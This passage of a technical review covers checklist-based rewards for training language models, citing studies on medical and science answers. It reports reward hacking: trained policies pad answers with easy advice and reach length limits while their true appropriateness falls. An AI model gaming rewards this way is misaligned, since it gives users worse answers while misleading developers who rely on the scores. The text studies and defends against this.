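The harm also depends on the subject. Without a checklist, two judge models both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in nearly every writing comparison. In science, they disagreed with each other almost completely. Language models made all of these judgments, so people still need to confirm the results.

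### How the checklist pays

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a checklist into a reward for training. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one overall score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the harm to the weighted sum. An answer that misses the most important decision loses a few points, which the policy can recover by adding easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer can run the same test on any checklist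 in an afternoon, which might prevent a wasted training run.

To fix this, they sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An answer that meets three of a group's four criteria earns nothing for that group, whereas a sum of equal weights would give it 75%. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

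| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping improved both scores compared with the weighted sum, but appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's. Judging the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, and grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third.

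Ordinary supervised training did better than any of these rewards. A model trained to imitate example answers released with the checklists scored about 35 on coverage, and its appropriateness ended above the untrained model's. However, it lost more than five points on a test of medical knowledge. A developer who can get good example answers should therefore compare against imitation before crediting a checklist reward with a gain.

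The success of grouping is compatible with the warning by Wang and colleagues against all-or-nothing rewards, because the two cases differ in how much has to go right at once. A policy that meets each of four criteria 80% of the time completes the group 41% of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. Requiring support for every sentence of a long answer can leave it with almost none.

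### Changing the list and stopping in time

A fixed checklist also gives the policy the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. It scores all the answers to one question on the same reduced list, so GRPO can still compare them.

Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded its answers on two benchmarks, the hard part of HealthBench and ResearchQA. Under ordinary training, Claude's scores rose for about 200 steps and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's HealthBench scores kept rising. By the end, every answer to the science questions had reached the length limit.

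| Criteria ignored at each step | HealthBench, best score | HealthBench, late average | ResearchQA, best score | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ignoring similar criteria together worked better, because if only one was ignored, a near-copy of it could keep rewarding the same shortcut.

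The best scores differ much less than the scores late in training, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would lose little. But the peak is hard to detect because it never appears in the training judge's score. A developer can find it by grading a sample of answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge, but in this experiment that judge cost 20 times as much per token.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the checklist, then measured how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without it. This measure needs no outside judge, and in all four of their main runs it peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' score peaked. It shows when the policy has stopped learning from the checklist, but not whether the checklist contains the right criteria, so it would not detect the fall in factual correctness that occurred even with a good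 judge.

DR Tulu, an open system for writing research reports, instead revises its checklists during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it among work arguing that a fixed list misses faults that appear only as the policy changes. For example, if the policy starts padding its answers, a new criterion can penalise the padding. Lv and colleagues list a score of 43.4 on their benchmark for the 8-billion-parameter version, but DR Tulu and their own system use different base models and search tools, so the effect of revising the checklists can't be isolated from the score.
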